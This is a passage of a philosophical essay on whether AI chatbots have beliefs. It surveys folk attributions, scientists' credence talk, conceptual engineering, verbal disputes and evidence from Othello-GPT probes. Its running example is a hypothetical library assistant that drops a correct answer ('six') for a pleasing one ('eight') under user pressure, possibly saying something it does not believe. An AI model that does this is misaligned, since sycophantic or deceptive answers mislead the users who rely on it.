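Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, lists ten attitudes that could lie behind the sentence "ChatGPT is conscious", and notes that much of his discussion applies to other mental descriptions of AI. In several of them, the speaker does not believe what the sentence says:

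- A company may describe its product in mental terms to attract customers. The makers of the companion chatbot Replika advertise a friend that cares, and state on another page that Replika is not sentient.
- Someone answering a survey may give the reply that seems expected, or say what supporters of AI say in order to show which side they are on.
- A user may treat the claim as true only in imagination, to make the conversation more enjoyable.
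- A person may accept the claim as a working assumption without judging it to be true, as scientists still use Newton's mechanics for many purposes.

The other attitudes on the list range from a state between believing and not believing, through ordinary belief, to delusion. People with any of the ten attitudes could give the same answer in a survey. Researchers often overlook this. *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (2024), for example, treats a person's attributions to a robot as a set of beliefs about it. Peters uses "attribution" only for the outward expression, which leaves open what the person thinks.

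One way to find out whether people mean belief words literally is to ask them. Huebner reports that Adam Arico and colleagues had people rate sentences on a scale from figuratively true to literally true, with clear metaphors such as "Einstein was an egghead" at one end and plain statements such as "Carpenters build houses" at the other. People tended to treat "Some corporations want tax cuts" as literally true. The same test would be easy to run on "ChatGPT thinks that Paris is in France".

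People's behavior can also show whether they mean what they say about machines. Peters counts it as a sign of real commitment when someone relies on a claim in reasoning and decisions and keeps to it despite contrary evidence. By that standard, Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who announced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious, clearly meant what he said. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* recounts that he even sought legal representation for the model.

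Colombatto and colleagues studied whether people who attribute mental states to ChatGPT are more likely to take its advice. Participants guessed which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw an answer labelled as ChatGPT's, and could then change their own. The answers actually came from earlier participants and were right only about 62% of the time. When the advice conflicted with their own answer, participants switched 58% of the time. Those who rated ChatGPT higher on knowing, reasoning and similar states took its advice more often, while those who attributed more feelings to it took its advice slightly less often. Those who thought it more likely to be conscious said they trusted it more in general, but they were no more likely to follow its advice.

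People who say that ChatGPT knows things also tend to act as if it did, which is some evidence that they aren't merely playing along. They could still be using shorthand, since someone who said "it knows a lot" to mean "its answers are usually right" would take its advice just as readily.

Chen and colleagues tried to change which mental capacities people ascribe to language models. Some participants first watched a video of up to five minutes that presented the models as machines, tools or companions, and others watched nothing. The companion video raised ratings for both cognitive and emotional capacities, but it didn't raise trust. People who had seen the tool video said they trusted the systems' output more than those who had seen the companion video. In the second study, participants answered factual questions with help from a fictitious system called Theta. They gave the same answer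 as Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. The videos made a difference only when Theta contradicted itself, for instance by saying that people can dive at a sunken city and then that diving there is banned. People who had seen the machine video agreed with such answers 57% of the time, compared with 62% for all participants. Changing how people describe a system's mind therefore seems to have at most a small effect on how much they rely on it, at least for quiz questions.

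### Scientists and degrees of belief

AI researchers also use belief words, often with numbers, as when they say that a model is 75% confident of an answer. Philosophers call this degree of confidence a credence and usually express it as a number between 0 and 1. Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that scientists who talk this way generally mean it literally.

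Keeling and Street begin by presuming that statements applying belief words to a model are meant literally. The statements look like descriptions of facts about the model, and scientists back them with measurements, which would be odd if they thought there was nothing to measure. Keeling and Street then try to rule out two ways the statements could be shorthand.

Researchers ascribe confidence to a model in claims about the world, such as who directed a film, as well as in claims about which word comes next. So when they call a model confident, they are probably not talking only about its probabilities for the next word.

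Alternatively, a scientist might mean only that the model yields useful probabilities. Engineers want these numbers to be calibrated, so that about 80% of the statements to which a model assigns 80% are true. A number can be calibrated without reflecting anything the model believes. But many researchers who develop these measurements say they want honest systems, which report their own confidence accurately. Some warn that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. Keeling and Street argue that this warning makes sense only if the researchers think the model has confidence of its own. They add that the researchers mean the same kind of state that people have. One group compares two models to two students who choose the same exam answer with different degrees of certainty.

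The argument works well for researchers who write about honesty but is weaker for the field as a whole. Keeling and Street allow that some scientists may not mean belief words literally, but they don't consider some kinds of shorthand. A researcher who calls a model "75% confident" might mean that its answers and choices over many prompts fit a single number, without claiming anything about what produces them. The speaker in Jessica's sketch may have meant something like this.

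Scientists can mean what they say about machine beliefs and still be wrong. Keeling and Street consider it plausible that language models have credences, or degrees of belief, but find the evidence inconclusive. They set aside models' reports about themselves because models are trained to imitate human talk. A better argument would be that credences best explain what models can do, such as finding their way around an environment described in text, but a model might also manage this by picking up statistical patterns in language. Researchers have also trained probes, small separate models that read a network's internal activity, to predict better than chance whether a statement is true. However, information about truth need not work as a belief, let alone as a degree of belief.

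Even if models have credences, the usual ways of measuring them may fail. A researcher can ask the assistant how sure it is that the library closes at six, but the program picks its reply partly at random, so an answer of "75%" might have been "90%". Asking a hundred times and counting the answers helps, but the spread of answers depends on settings that the user chooses, including the temperature, which controls how often the program picks less likely words. Keeling and Street think there are reasonable default settings, but that nobody has explained why the spread under those settings should match a credence.

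The remaining method is to read the model's output probabilities directly. Suppose that, when asked whether the library closes at six, the model gives these probabilities for its first word (the numbers are invented): "yes" 0.50, "sure" 0.10, "no" 0.20, "probably" 0.15 and everything else 0.05. The probability of "yes" alone is 0.50, but "sure" means the same, so the credence should perhaps be 0.60. The irrelevant words should perhaps drop out as well, which gives

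credence = P(yes or sure) / P(yes, sure or no) = 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75

This ignores "probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim, and there is no obvious way to combine a 15% chance of saying "probably" with a 60% chance of saying yes. Rewording the question can also change all the numbers.

If Keeling and Street are right about what scientists mean and about the evidence, a large scientific literature contains literal claims that could all be false.

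### What usage can establish

Perhaps many people sincerely say that ChatGPT knows or thinks something because the ordinary notion of belief already covers such machines. One test, in the spirit of Shanahan's question about "really" knowing, is to tell people how the machine works and see whether they take the word back. The machine video, a small test of this kind, explained how language models produce text and did not noticeably change the mental capacities people ascribed to them. So the high ratings for knowing and reasoning don't seem to depend on people never having heard how the systems work. But a few minutes of talk about companionship raised the ratings, which suggests that many people have no firm view about how these words apply to chatbots.

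Alternatively, the ordinary notion of belief may be changing, as Turing predicted and Schwitzgebel still expects. New usage alone doesn't show this, because the machines have changed too. When computers began to win at chess, nobody needed a new meaning of "win". To show that the concept had changed, researchers would have to find people calling a machine a believer when earlier speakers, knowing the same facts about it, would have refused to.

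The surveys so far don't show people ascribing more mental capacities to AI. Between November 2024 and August 2025, the average rating for knowing and similar capacities fell from 5.6 to 5.2 out of 7, and the average for the group that includes thoughts and beliefs hardly changed. The average rating for consciousness fell from about 26 out of 100 in July 2023 to about 22 a year later. Colombatto and colleagues suspect that the drop in consciousness ratings reflects differences between the samples. Chen and colleagues wonder whether people ascribe fewer capacities as they become more familiar with the technology. These are short periods, and the latest figures are more than a year old.

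People may also be mistaken. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, saw users credit it with understanding and called this "powerful delusional thinking". Peters argues that many current claims about conscious chatbots go beyond the evidence and what most experts accept. That argument applies to belief only if belief requires consciousness. McLaughlin and Rose accept that ordinary people can be wrong about minds, but they put the burden of proof on whoever says so. In the case of belief, that person has to name something that belief requires and chatbots lack.

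How easily people could be wrong when they use belief words about machines depends on what the ordinary notion of belief contains. If it contains only criteria for applying the word, such as what something says and does, people who have watched a chatbot closely are unlikely to all be wrong. If it also requires a stored inner cause, they could all be wrong, because nobody can see one by chatting. Suppose nine in ten people said, and meant, that the assistant thought the library closed at six. Ines would know she was speaking ordinary English, but Viktor could still ask what those people assumed was happening inside the assistant, and whether it was happening.

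## When changing a concept is justified and when it changes the subject

The word "planet" had no definition until the International Astronomical Union gave it one in 2006. Astronomers had discovered many rocky and icy objects with sizes and orbits like Pluto's. One of them, Eris, was more massive than Pluto, and nobody could say whether it was a tenth planet. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, the new definition requires a planet to orbit the Sun, have enough mass for its gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. This definition excluded Pluto but kept the other eight planets.

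The library assistant raises a similar difficulty for "belief". It resembles familiar believers in some ways, and the ordinary notion may not settle whether it has beliefs. Researchers could adopt a new definition, as the astronomers did. But redefining belief could do more damage, because people use the concept to decide whom to trust and blame, while little outside astronomy depends on what counts as a planet.

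### From fish to piscis

The best-known standards for judging such a change come from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who set them out in 1950. He called the procedure explication: replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one that can do its work in some theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* explains, a concept needs explication only if it isn't clear or exact enough for a particular purpose, so whoever proposes a change has to name the purpose. Carnap then asks four things of the new concept:

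- It should be similar to the old one, so that people can use it in most cases where they used the old one.
- It should be exact, with explicit rules that connect it to other well-understood concepts.
- It should be fruitful, which means that it supports many general statements, such as scientific laws.
- It should be simple, and so should the laws that mention it.

One of Carnap's examples is "fish". The everyday concept suits fishmongers but not zoologists, who replaced it with a concept he calls "piscis", the Latin word for a fish. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, uses a simplified definition of a piscis as a cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate.

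The new concept is only partly similar to the old one. Cod and herring fall under both, but whales, which people used to call fish, don't count as piscis, and neither do starfish or cuttlefish. The MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?* notes that the Oxford English Dictionary still records a popular sense of "fish" that covers any animal living exclusively in the water, alongside the scientific one. Carnap accepted losses of this kind if the new concept made up for them in other ways.

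Piscis is more exact, since a biologist can check whether an animal has a backbone and whether it is cold-blooded. It is also more fruitful. While whales counted as fish, zoologists could generalize little about how fish breathe or raise their young, because whales have lungs and feed their young on milk. Simplicity matters least, and Carnap uses it to choose between concepts that otherwise do about equally well. Brun's definition is simple, but a little too simple, because sea snakes meet it.

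All four requirements are matters of degree, and they can conflict. Brun concludes that an inexact concept has no single correct replacement, only better and worse ones for a given theory. How much each requirement should count also depends on the aim. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, follows the philosopher Jonah Schupbach in separating two aims. Someone who wants a better tool for science will accept as much dissimilarity as fruitfulness requires, while someone trying to understand the old concept will put similarity first.

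Suppose a researcher proposes to define a system's degree of belief as the kind of number that Smolin and Wilder infer from a model's outputs. AI researchers have several working definitions like this. The proposal is exact and may be fruitful, but it is less similar to the ordinary notion because it leaves out conviction and doesn't specify where the information is stored. An engineer who wants to predict the library assistant might reasonably accept these omissions. But the definition wouldn't answer Viktor's question, which is whether the assistant believed anything in the sense he has always used.

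A laboratory can adopt a technical concept of belief while everyone else keeps the ordinary one. Pinder notes that a physicist who replaces "warmer" with "higher in temperature" at work can still use "warmer" to compare potatoes and carrots at dinner. Adopting a technical concept becomes a problem when someone presents a result about that concept as the answer to a question people asked using the ordinary one.

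### Strawson's objection

In 1963, the philosopher P. F. Strawson objected to Carnap's method, writing that to lay down rules for a scientific concept is not to solve a typical philosophical problem "but to change the subject". He compared the method to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart.

Philosophers often quote the slogan on its own. Pinder reconstructs the argument behind it, which runs roughly as follows:

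1. Philosophical problems often arise when people reflect on concepts from daily life, such as those they use in court or in judging someone's character, and find themselves driven to a conclusion they can't accept.
2. To solve such a problem, one has to show either where the reasoning went wrong or why the conclusion is acceptable after all. One also has to explain why things seemed otherwise.
3. Concepts made for science serve narrower purposes than everyday ones. They can't take over all the work of the everyday concepts, and they don't give rise to the same problems.
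4. So rules for using a scientific concept leave the original problem unsolved.

Strawson uses warmth as an illustration. The same bath can feel warm to one person and cold to another, which can tempt us to conclude that the bath itself is neither. A thermometer reading of 30 degrees doesn't explain what is wrong with that reasoning or why it was tempting.

The puzzle about the assistant is similar. The assistant answers, plans and backs down much as a person with opinions would, which suggests that it believed something. But it is also a program that extends a text one token at a time, which suggests that it didn't. If the researcher reports that the number for "the library closes at six" was 0.7, Viktor learns something about the assistant, but not which of these two lines of thought went wrong.

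According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap replied that many philosophical problems come from the vague and ambiguous language used to state them. A more precise language may make the original problem disappear, which he considered the right outcome if the problem was never genuine. He added that ordinary language has no special authority, because it is an accident that people grow up with the languages they have.

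Carnap may be right about belief. If "belief" has a thin sense and a thick one, separating them could remove much of the disagreement between Ines and Viktor. But someone would first have to show that the two senses caused the disagreement by studying how people use the ordinary word, which is what Strawson was asking philosophers to do. Carnap's reply therefore works only after much of that study has been done.

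If the aim is practical, the second premise is the one to question. A hospital deciding whether to act on an AI system's diagnosis needs to know what the system will do and how often it is right. It doesn't need an explanation of why talk of machine belief seems paradoxical. Strawson's argument gives no reason to reject a new concept for that purpose.

### Keeping the function

Other replies deny that revising a concept has to change the subject. In *How Not to Change the Subject*, Sally Haslanger (2020) defends the project of improving concepts, which she has applied to gender and race. According to a critical paper, *How Not to Not Change the Subject*, she answers that a concept's function is essential to it but its content isn't. On this view, a revision that changes the content but preserves the function produces a better version of the same concept. Michael Prinzing and Amie Thomasson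 also look to function. Thomasson points out that Carnap wanted concepts for science, while Strawson cared about everything else that people do with them.

Mathematics has a clean case of a replacement that keeps the function. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes it from the logician W. V. Quine. An ordered pair is two things in a fixed order, so that (3, 5) differs from (5, 3). For a long time nobody could say what sort of object a pair was. Quine observed that mathematicians need only one thing from it:

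if (x, y) = (z, w), then x = z and y = w

The mathematician Kazimierz Kuratowski found a set that meets the condition:

(x, y) = {{x}, {x, y}}

On this definition, (3, 5) is {{3}, {3, 5}} and (5, 3) is {{5}, {3, 5}}, which are different sets, as they should be. The definition serves the one purpose mathematicians had for ordered pairs, so it is hard to see what someone would mean by complaining that it changes the subject, even though people who plot a point on a graph aren't thinking about sets of sets. The same defence would work for a revised concept of belief if talk of belief also served a single purpose.

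### What people use belief talk for

The concept of belief has at least three uses, one of which is prediction. If a friend believes the library closes at six, she will probably set out before then, and she will say no if asked whether it is open at seven.

People also talk about beliefs to hold one another accountable. A friend who says closing time is eight while believing it is six has lied, unlike a friend who believed it was eight and later changed her mind. We can ask the second friend why she believed it, and blame her if she had no good reason and we missed closing time because of her.

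The third job concerns what philosophers call testimony, which is learning something from another person's word. When a friend tells us that the library closes at six, we usually suppose that she believes it and wouldn't believe it without some evidence, so we rely on her belief as a sign that it's true.

In adult humans, one state normally serves all three functions. The friend's belief guides her plans, makes her answerable for what she says, and came from something like a notice on the library door. In the assistant, one function can be present without the others, so a revision that preserves one may damage another.

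Suppose people agreed to say that a system believes whatever would best predict its answers and plans. This standard is useful for prediction, but it is generous, like the computer scientist John McCarthy's definitions, which credit even thermostats with beliefs. Before the user objected, the assistant would count as believing that the library closes at six. If it then moved the library visit to seven in the schedule, it would count as believing that the library closes at eight.

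Suppose someone hears only that the assistant "now believes the library closes at eight". If a friend had changed her view, we would assume she had learned something about the library's hours. The assistant's only new information was that the user was unhappy, so a listener who took the report in the usual way would give the new answer more weight than it deserves. With the revised meaning, we could still use the word to predict what the assistant does next, but it would be a worse guide to when the library closes.

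The revision could also lead people to blame the wrong party. If the assistant said "eight" but left the library visit scheduled for a quarter past five and the reminder set for five, the new standard might imply that it had said something it didn't believe. That sounds like lying, so people may blame the assistant when they should ask why its developers trained it to give in so easily.

How much harm this would do is an empirical question. The video experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that the harm might be small, but their participants still spoke ordinary English.

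A revision in the opposite direction would restrict belief to those who can answer for what they say by giving reasons, keeping their commitments and accepting blame. This would stop people from treating the assistant's apology like a friend's change of mind. But it would also mean that dogs and babies don't have beliefs. When we think a dog believes its ball is behind the sofa, we predict that it will look there, and we would need another word for whatever makes that prediction work.

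On Haslanger's account, whether either revision keeps the subject depends on which job is the concept's function. If she says it is all three together, a revision keeps the subject only if the machine states it counts as beliefs could do all three jobs, and the assistant's behaviour under mild pressure is a reason to doubt that they could. If she picks one job as essential, she needs an argument for the choice. I don't see how facts about usage could supply one, since people use the word for all three.

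McPherson and Plunkett (2024) think that several concerns lie behind the question of whether inquirers are still on the same topic, and that the right way to weigh them depends on the context. If so, an engineer who only ever wanted predictions could adopt the generous standard without changing the topic, but a judge who wants to know whether anyone lied could not.

### Keeping the topic, or choosing a new word

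The philosopher Herman Cappelen looks for continuity in topics instead of functions. He thinks people can keep discussing the same topic while the meanings of their words shift, and this seems true of many long debates. People argued about marriage before and after same-sex couples could legally marry, and few would say the topic had changed. Likewise, if "belief" comes to cover chatbots, historians will probably say that Turing was discussing the same topic as people who use the word in that later sense.

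But a reply can stay on topic without answering the question, as when someone asks when the library closes and is told when it opens. Sundell (2020), in *Changing the Subject*, argues that Cappelen's reply succeeds if Strawson's objection rests on everyday judgements about whether people are saying the same thing or discussing the same topic, but fails against another version of the objection. Belleri (2021), in *Downplaying the change of subject objection to conceptual engineering*, finds both the appeal to topics and the appeal to function inadequate.

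Chalmers is more willing to admit to changing the subject. In *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, Chalmers (2020) distinguishes re-engineering, which repairs or replaces an old concept, from building a new concept from scratch. He also distinguishes giving an old word a new meaning from introducing a new word. Strawson's objection is strongest when an old word is given a new meaning. Someone who introduces a new word can admit to changing the subject and say that the new subject is interesting too. Chalmers often sees no need to choose between the concepts, since each may be useful for something.

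Chalmers thinks that, for theoretical purposes, anything one can say with a redefined old word one can also say with a new one. In practice, the old word keeps its associations. "Civil union" never had the standing of "marriage", even where a law gave it similar effects. Chalmers faced the same choice between an old word and a new one when he and Andy Clark argued that Otto, a man who keeps in a notebook what other people keep in memory, has beliefs that are partly in the notebook. They could have called these states "e-beliefs" and claimed only that e-beliefs play the important role of beliefs. They kept the word "belief" because they thought it already applied, and because it would lead people to treat the notebook as playing that role.

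A cautious speaker may want to avoid the old word's associations when describing the assistant. A new word would let engineers predict the assistant's behaviour without implying that it had weighed any evidence about the library, but it would not answer Viktor's question.

### If "belief" names a kind

So far the argument has assumed that the ordinary notion determines what "belief" is about. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made famous a theory of reference on which many words don't work that way. "Water" refers to the kind of stuff people have been drinking and washing in, whatever they think it is. People who thought water was an element were wrong about it, but they were still talking about water. Pinder points out that this theory changes what Strawson's problems are about. A puzzle about knowledge would then come from confusion about knowledge itself, and studying the everyday concept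 might not help.

The same idea supports what Posłajko calls the Lycan-Stich argument, after Stich and the philosopher William Lycan. Its target is the claim that nobody has beliefs because common sense describes them so badly:

1. "Belief" refers to whatever kind of state has the right causal and historical connection to people's use of the word.
2. That connection can survive even if much of what people say about the kind is false.
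3. So even large errors in the ordinary picture of belief don't show that there are no beliefs.

If this is right, it also protects many theories of machine belief from the charge of changing the subject. Someone might discover that human beliefs aren't separate inner causes, or that conviction has nothing to do with them, and still be talking about the state Sydney is in when she goes to the fridge. The assistant would believe that the library closes at six if it were in a state of the same kind. Ordinary speakers could all be wrong about whether it is, just as people can mistake pyrite for gold.

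The first premise requires "belief" to refer to a single kind, but Sydney's state belongs to many. It is a state of a brain, a state of a living animal, and a state that carries information and guides action. People have applied the word to states that belong to all these kinds at once, so we can't determine from its history which kind it refers to. The assistant has no beliefs if the word refers to a kind of brain state, but it may have them if the word refers to a kind of information-carrying state.

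Posłajko concludes that "belief" is plastic, which in philosophy of language means that small changes in how people use the word change what it refers to. "Gold" isn't plastic, because there is a metal it keeps referring to even as opinions about the metal change. If Posłajko is right that believers are more like valves than like predators, "belief" has nothing comparable to keep its reference the same.

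Plasticity makes revision easy, but it also brings back Strawson's objection. Suppose people gradually start to say that chatbots believe things, and the reference of "belief" shifts with this usage. They will then be speaking the truth, but they won't have shown that Viktor was wrong, because he denied a different claim in 2026.

Chalmers thinks this matters less than it seems. He argues that if everyone treats "marriage" as including same-sex couples, it makes little practical difference whether the word's history still ties it to unions between men and women. That seems right for marriage, where the point of the change was to alter how people treat one another. His argument is less convincing for someone who wants to find out what the assistant was doing when it said "six".

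### Dropping the word

Ines and Viktor may by now wonder whether they disagree only about a word. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, offers a way to find out. He starts with a story by the philosopher William James, in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. The question is whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does in the sense that he passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but not in the sense that he is at some point behind it. Once people distinguish these two senses of "going round", they have nothing left to argue about.

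Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some word means. One of them can still be wrong. If Ines and Viktor both intend to use "believe" as other English speakers do, and those speakers apply it only where there is conviction, then Ines is mistaken about English, and correcting her would teach her nothing about the assistant.

His test has three steps. The first is to bar the disputed word and its obvious synonyms. The second is to look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties disagree about as part of their original disagreement. As a rough guide, a sentence meets this condition if agreeing that it is true would lead both parties to answer yes to the original question, and agreeing that it is false would lead both to answer no. The third step, if there is no such sentence, is to conclude that the dispute was verbal.

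So Ines and Viktor may no longer say "believe", "think" or "know". They already agree about what the assistant said and would say. They can still try the sentence "The network had a stored state that carried the closing time and shaped the plan." If both accepted it, Viktor might change his answer to yes. If both rejected it, Viktor would say no, but Ines wouldn't, because she is an interpretationist and judges by how well the behaviour makes sense. Similarly, Viktor's answer may depend on whether "The assistant was conscious when it answered" is true, but hers doesn't. Neither sentence passes the test, although both are about real and difficult matters of fact.

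Another pair of people could have a factual dispute. If both held that belief requires a stored inner state and differed only over whether the network had one, the first sentence would capture their whole disagreement. Chalmers insists that the same sentence can be the subject of a verbal dispute between some people and a substantive one between others.

Before Ines and Viktor give up, they can try what Chalmers calls the subscript gambit, replacing "belief" with two new terms. Belief₁ is having behaviour that the belief would explain well, and belief₂ is belief₁ together with conscious experience. They agree that the assistant had belief₁ about the library. They can then ask what each kind of belief matters for, such as whether belief₁ is enough to make "eight" deceptive, or whether someone's word deserves trust only if belief₂ lies behind it. If they disagree about these questions, and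 that is why they disagreed in the first place, they had a real dispute about trust and blame. If they agree about all of them, they disagree only about how to use the word "belief".

The test can fail when a language has no other words for stating the disagreement. If "good" were a language's only moral word, barring it would leave speakers unable to state a moral disagreement that could still be real. Chalmers thinks that in English this happens only with words for especially basic concepts. "Belief" doesn't seem to be one of them, since Ines and Viktor can both say in other words what they take belief to be. "Conscious" is a more likely candidate, which may be why disputes about machine belief so often turn into disputes about machine consciousness.

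Even a purely verbal dispute can be worth settling. Chalmers mentions contracts, and words like "marriage" and "torture", where a great deal depends on what people agree the words cover. "Belief" can matter in this way in law, because whether a false statement is fraudulent may depend on whether the speaker believed it. If the user missed the library because the assistant said "eight", and a court had to apply such a rule to the assistant itself, the judge would have to decide what "belief" covers, even if everyone agreed about what the assistant had done.

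## Keeping the ordinary notion and counting some AI systems as believers

If some AI systems already meet the ordinary standards for belief, we can count them as believers without redefining the word. This view avoids the objection that redefining belief changes the subject, but its defenders still have to say what the ordinary standards are and show that some AI systems meet them.

### From knowing to believing

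The shortest argument goes through knowledge:

1. Language models know many facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France.
2. Whatever knows a fact also believes it.
3. So language models have beliefs.

The philosopher Thomas Hofweber and three computer scientists set out this argument in *Are language models rational?*, but they think its first premise needs more support. We can learn facts by using a model, but it doesn't follow that the model knows them. People learn what words mean from a dictionary and which animals have passed by from tracks in the snow, though neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. Both only carry information, and the same might be true of a model.

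The second premise, that knowledge requires belief, is also weaker than it looks for anyone who wants to keep the ordinary notion. Nearly all philosophers accept it, but many ordinary speakers attribute knowledge without belief, both to people like Kate and to chatbots. A defender can reply that knowledge requires only thin belief, which needs no conviction. But then the argument shows only that models have thin beliefs, which Viktor may never have denied.

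Unlike a dictionary, the library assistant used its information to plan someone's afternoon. It said "six", put the library first and set a reminder for five. What must a system do with information to count as believing it?

### Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

Interpretationists answer that it has to act in ways that the belief would explain well. Harvey Lederman, who wrote *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* with Kyle Mahowald, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make this condition more definite by bringing in rationality and prediction. The argument then runs:

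1. A system has beliefs and desires if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.
2. For some AI systems, a hypothesis of this kind does predict their actions well enough.
3. So some AI systems have beliefs and desires.

The library assistant fits this pattern until the user objects. If it wanted the user to get every errand done and believed that the library closes at six, it would schedule the library for the afternoon, set the reminder well before six and advise against going at seven. The early reminder would be harder to explain if it had believed that the library closed at eight.

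The switch to "eight" has several possible explanations. The assistant may have taken the user's doubt as evidence and changed its mind. If so, it should now be willing to move the library visit to seven. It may still believe "six" but want to please, in which case it might say "eight" and leave the reminder at five. Or it may have wanted all along to give the reply a user would like best, which requires beliefs about users but none about the library. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, points out that people converse for reasons, as when we ask a question because we want to know something and believe the hearer may know it. To find out what the assistant believed, we also have to work out what it wanted.

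More behaviour would rule out some of these hypotheses, but probably not all, because a different belief combined with a different desire can explain the same behaviour. A planner might also schedule an early visit to the library because it believes that the library closes at eight and wants the user to avoid the evening crowd. We can usually dismiss such alternatives with a friend because we know roughly what people want. We know less about what the assistant wants, if it wants anything, since its developers may have rewarded accuracy, helpfulness and agreeableness all at once.

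This doesn't refute the argument. If every interpretation that predicts well attributes some beliefs to the assistant, then by the first premise it has beliefs, even if there is no fact about exactly which ones. But Ines made a more specific claim, that the assistant believed the library closes at six. The argument supports that claim only if every interpretation that predicts well attributes that particular belief to the assistant.

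"Well enough" is also an easy standard to meet unless it is made stricter. The view doesn't require consciousness or even intelligence, and Lederman and Mahowald accept that very simple creatures could have beliefs on it. Whether the view preserves the ordinary notion depends on Posłajko's distinction. The view keeps the evidence people use to ascribe beliefs, but drops the assumption that a stored inner state produces the behaviour. If that assumption is part of the ordinary notion, the first premise already revises it.

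A dispositional account leads to much the same result. *AI Wellbeing* quotes the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus, who holds that to believe something is to be disposed, given one's desires and circumstances, to act as if it were true. Consider a language agent whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. On Marcus's account, we would have to test the agent's beliefs and desires together, as with the assistant, by checking whether it generally acts like something that wants the party to happen and has views about how to arrange it.

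### What language models represent

Representationalists look at a system's internal states to decide whether it has beliefs. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (first circulated in 2024, published in 2026), Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have internal states that represent the world and whether the models have stable dispositions to act. They say that nearly every theory of belief requires one or both.

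Their main example for the first part is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". The researchers never described the rules or the board to the model, but it still learned to produce mostly legal moves. To find out how, they trained probes to read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

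A probe might find information that the model never uses, so the researchers edited the activations to change the state of a square. The model's moves changed to suit the edited board. It also did as well on games that began with an opening move the researchers had kept out of its training, which is hard to explain if it had only memorized games.

Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from the leading theories of representation and argue that language models satisfy each.

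| Condition on a representation | Some of their evidence |
|---|---|
| It carries information about the world | The probes of Othello-GPT, and others that read the location of cities from a model's activations |
| It affects what the system does | The edits to Othello-GPT's board |
| It takes part in familiar kinds of reasoning | One network first memorized sums in clock-style arithmetic, then learned a general method and dropped the memorized answers |
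| Its structure mirrors what it represents | After seeing colour codes for shades of red, GPT-3 could predict the codes for blues |
| A process of selection produced it | Training keeps the weights that reduce error, much as natural selection keeps useful traits |

The evidence is mixed. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Othello-GPT seems to pick its moves partly by thousands of narrow rules, and that some models that learn "A is B" fail on "B is A". They also admit that a robot vacuum cleaner might meet some of the conditions for representation to a degree, but they argue that language models meet them to a much higher degree, which makes the case for representation strong.

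But a representation need not be a belief. Suppose a probe found a state in the library assistant that represented a closing time of six, and editing that state changed the assistant's plan. The state would have helped produce the plan, but it might represent the closing time the user expected, or one from a typical timetable, rather than the one the assistant took to be true. Goldstein and Levinstein consider also requiring that the system mark some contents as true and rely on that mark when it produces text, which could exclude such cases. Researchers disagree about whether anyone has found such a mark.

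### Dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein reach no verdict on the second question. They don't see it as a problem that a chatbot can only write, since a person who could act only by typing could still have beliefs and desires, and people already do a good deal of their work that way. In one experiment, models played the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. A version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers as the proposer if it had already played the responder, so it seems to have taken the other player's position into account.

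They worry more about instability. Slightly rewording a question can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal. They suggest two replies. One is that each conversation involves a separate agent, with its own beliefs and desires. That may help when a model says "six" on Monday and "eight" in a new chat on Tuesday, but the library assistant gave both answers in the same conversation.

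Their other reply is that a stable desire to please may explain the changing answers. On this view, the assistant is lying when it says "eight", and it could only lie if it had a belief to lie about. The reply fits the library case well. But if the assistant says whatever pleases, its first answer, "six", is poor evidence that it believed that, and Ines would have to rely on the schedule or on something inside the network to judge what it believed.

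Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to become easier for representationalists, because researchers can examine everything that happens inside a model, which they can't do with a human brain. But Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, consider methods that match inner states with beliefs too fragile unless the study of behaviour supports them. This concern applies even on a representationalist view, where a state counts as a belief partly because of what it does. If a state guides behaviour under one wording but not another, full access to the network won't make it a clear case of belief.

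Later agents have strengthened the evidence. A coding agent can break a large task into parts, edit many files, run tests and change its approach when something fails. Often it writes out a plan and follows it. To predict what it will do next, it helps to ask what it takes the state of the code to be, and ascribing a belief answers exactly that kind of question. Goldstein and Levinstein find this behaviour hard to dismiss, but they list three complications:

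- A user sets the agent's goals.
- Many agents start each session with no memory of the last one, so they don't build up a lasting set of beliefs.
- Pre-training, fine-tuning, the developer's instructions and the user's instructions all pull on the agent's behaviour, and no clear order of priority unites them.

The first two complications seem less serious for belief than for desire. An employee who carries out someone else's plan needs beliefs about how to do it, and a person with severe amnesia can believe that it is raining while looking at the rain. An agent that saves notes between sessions also has some of the continuity that other agents lack. The third complication is harder to answer because it repeats the problem of instability. If the assistant's accuracy comes from one source and its readiness to agree from another, it may have no single point of view that includes the belief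 that the library closed at six.

### Starting from what people can see

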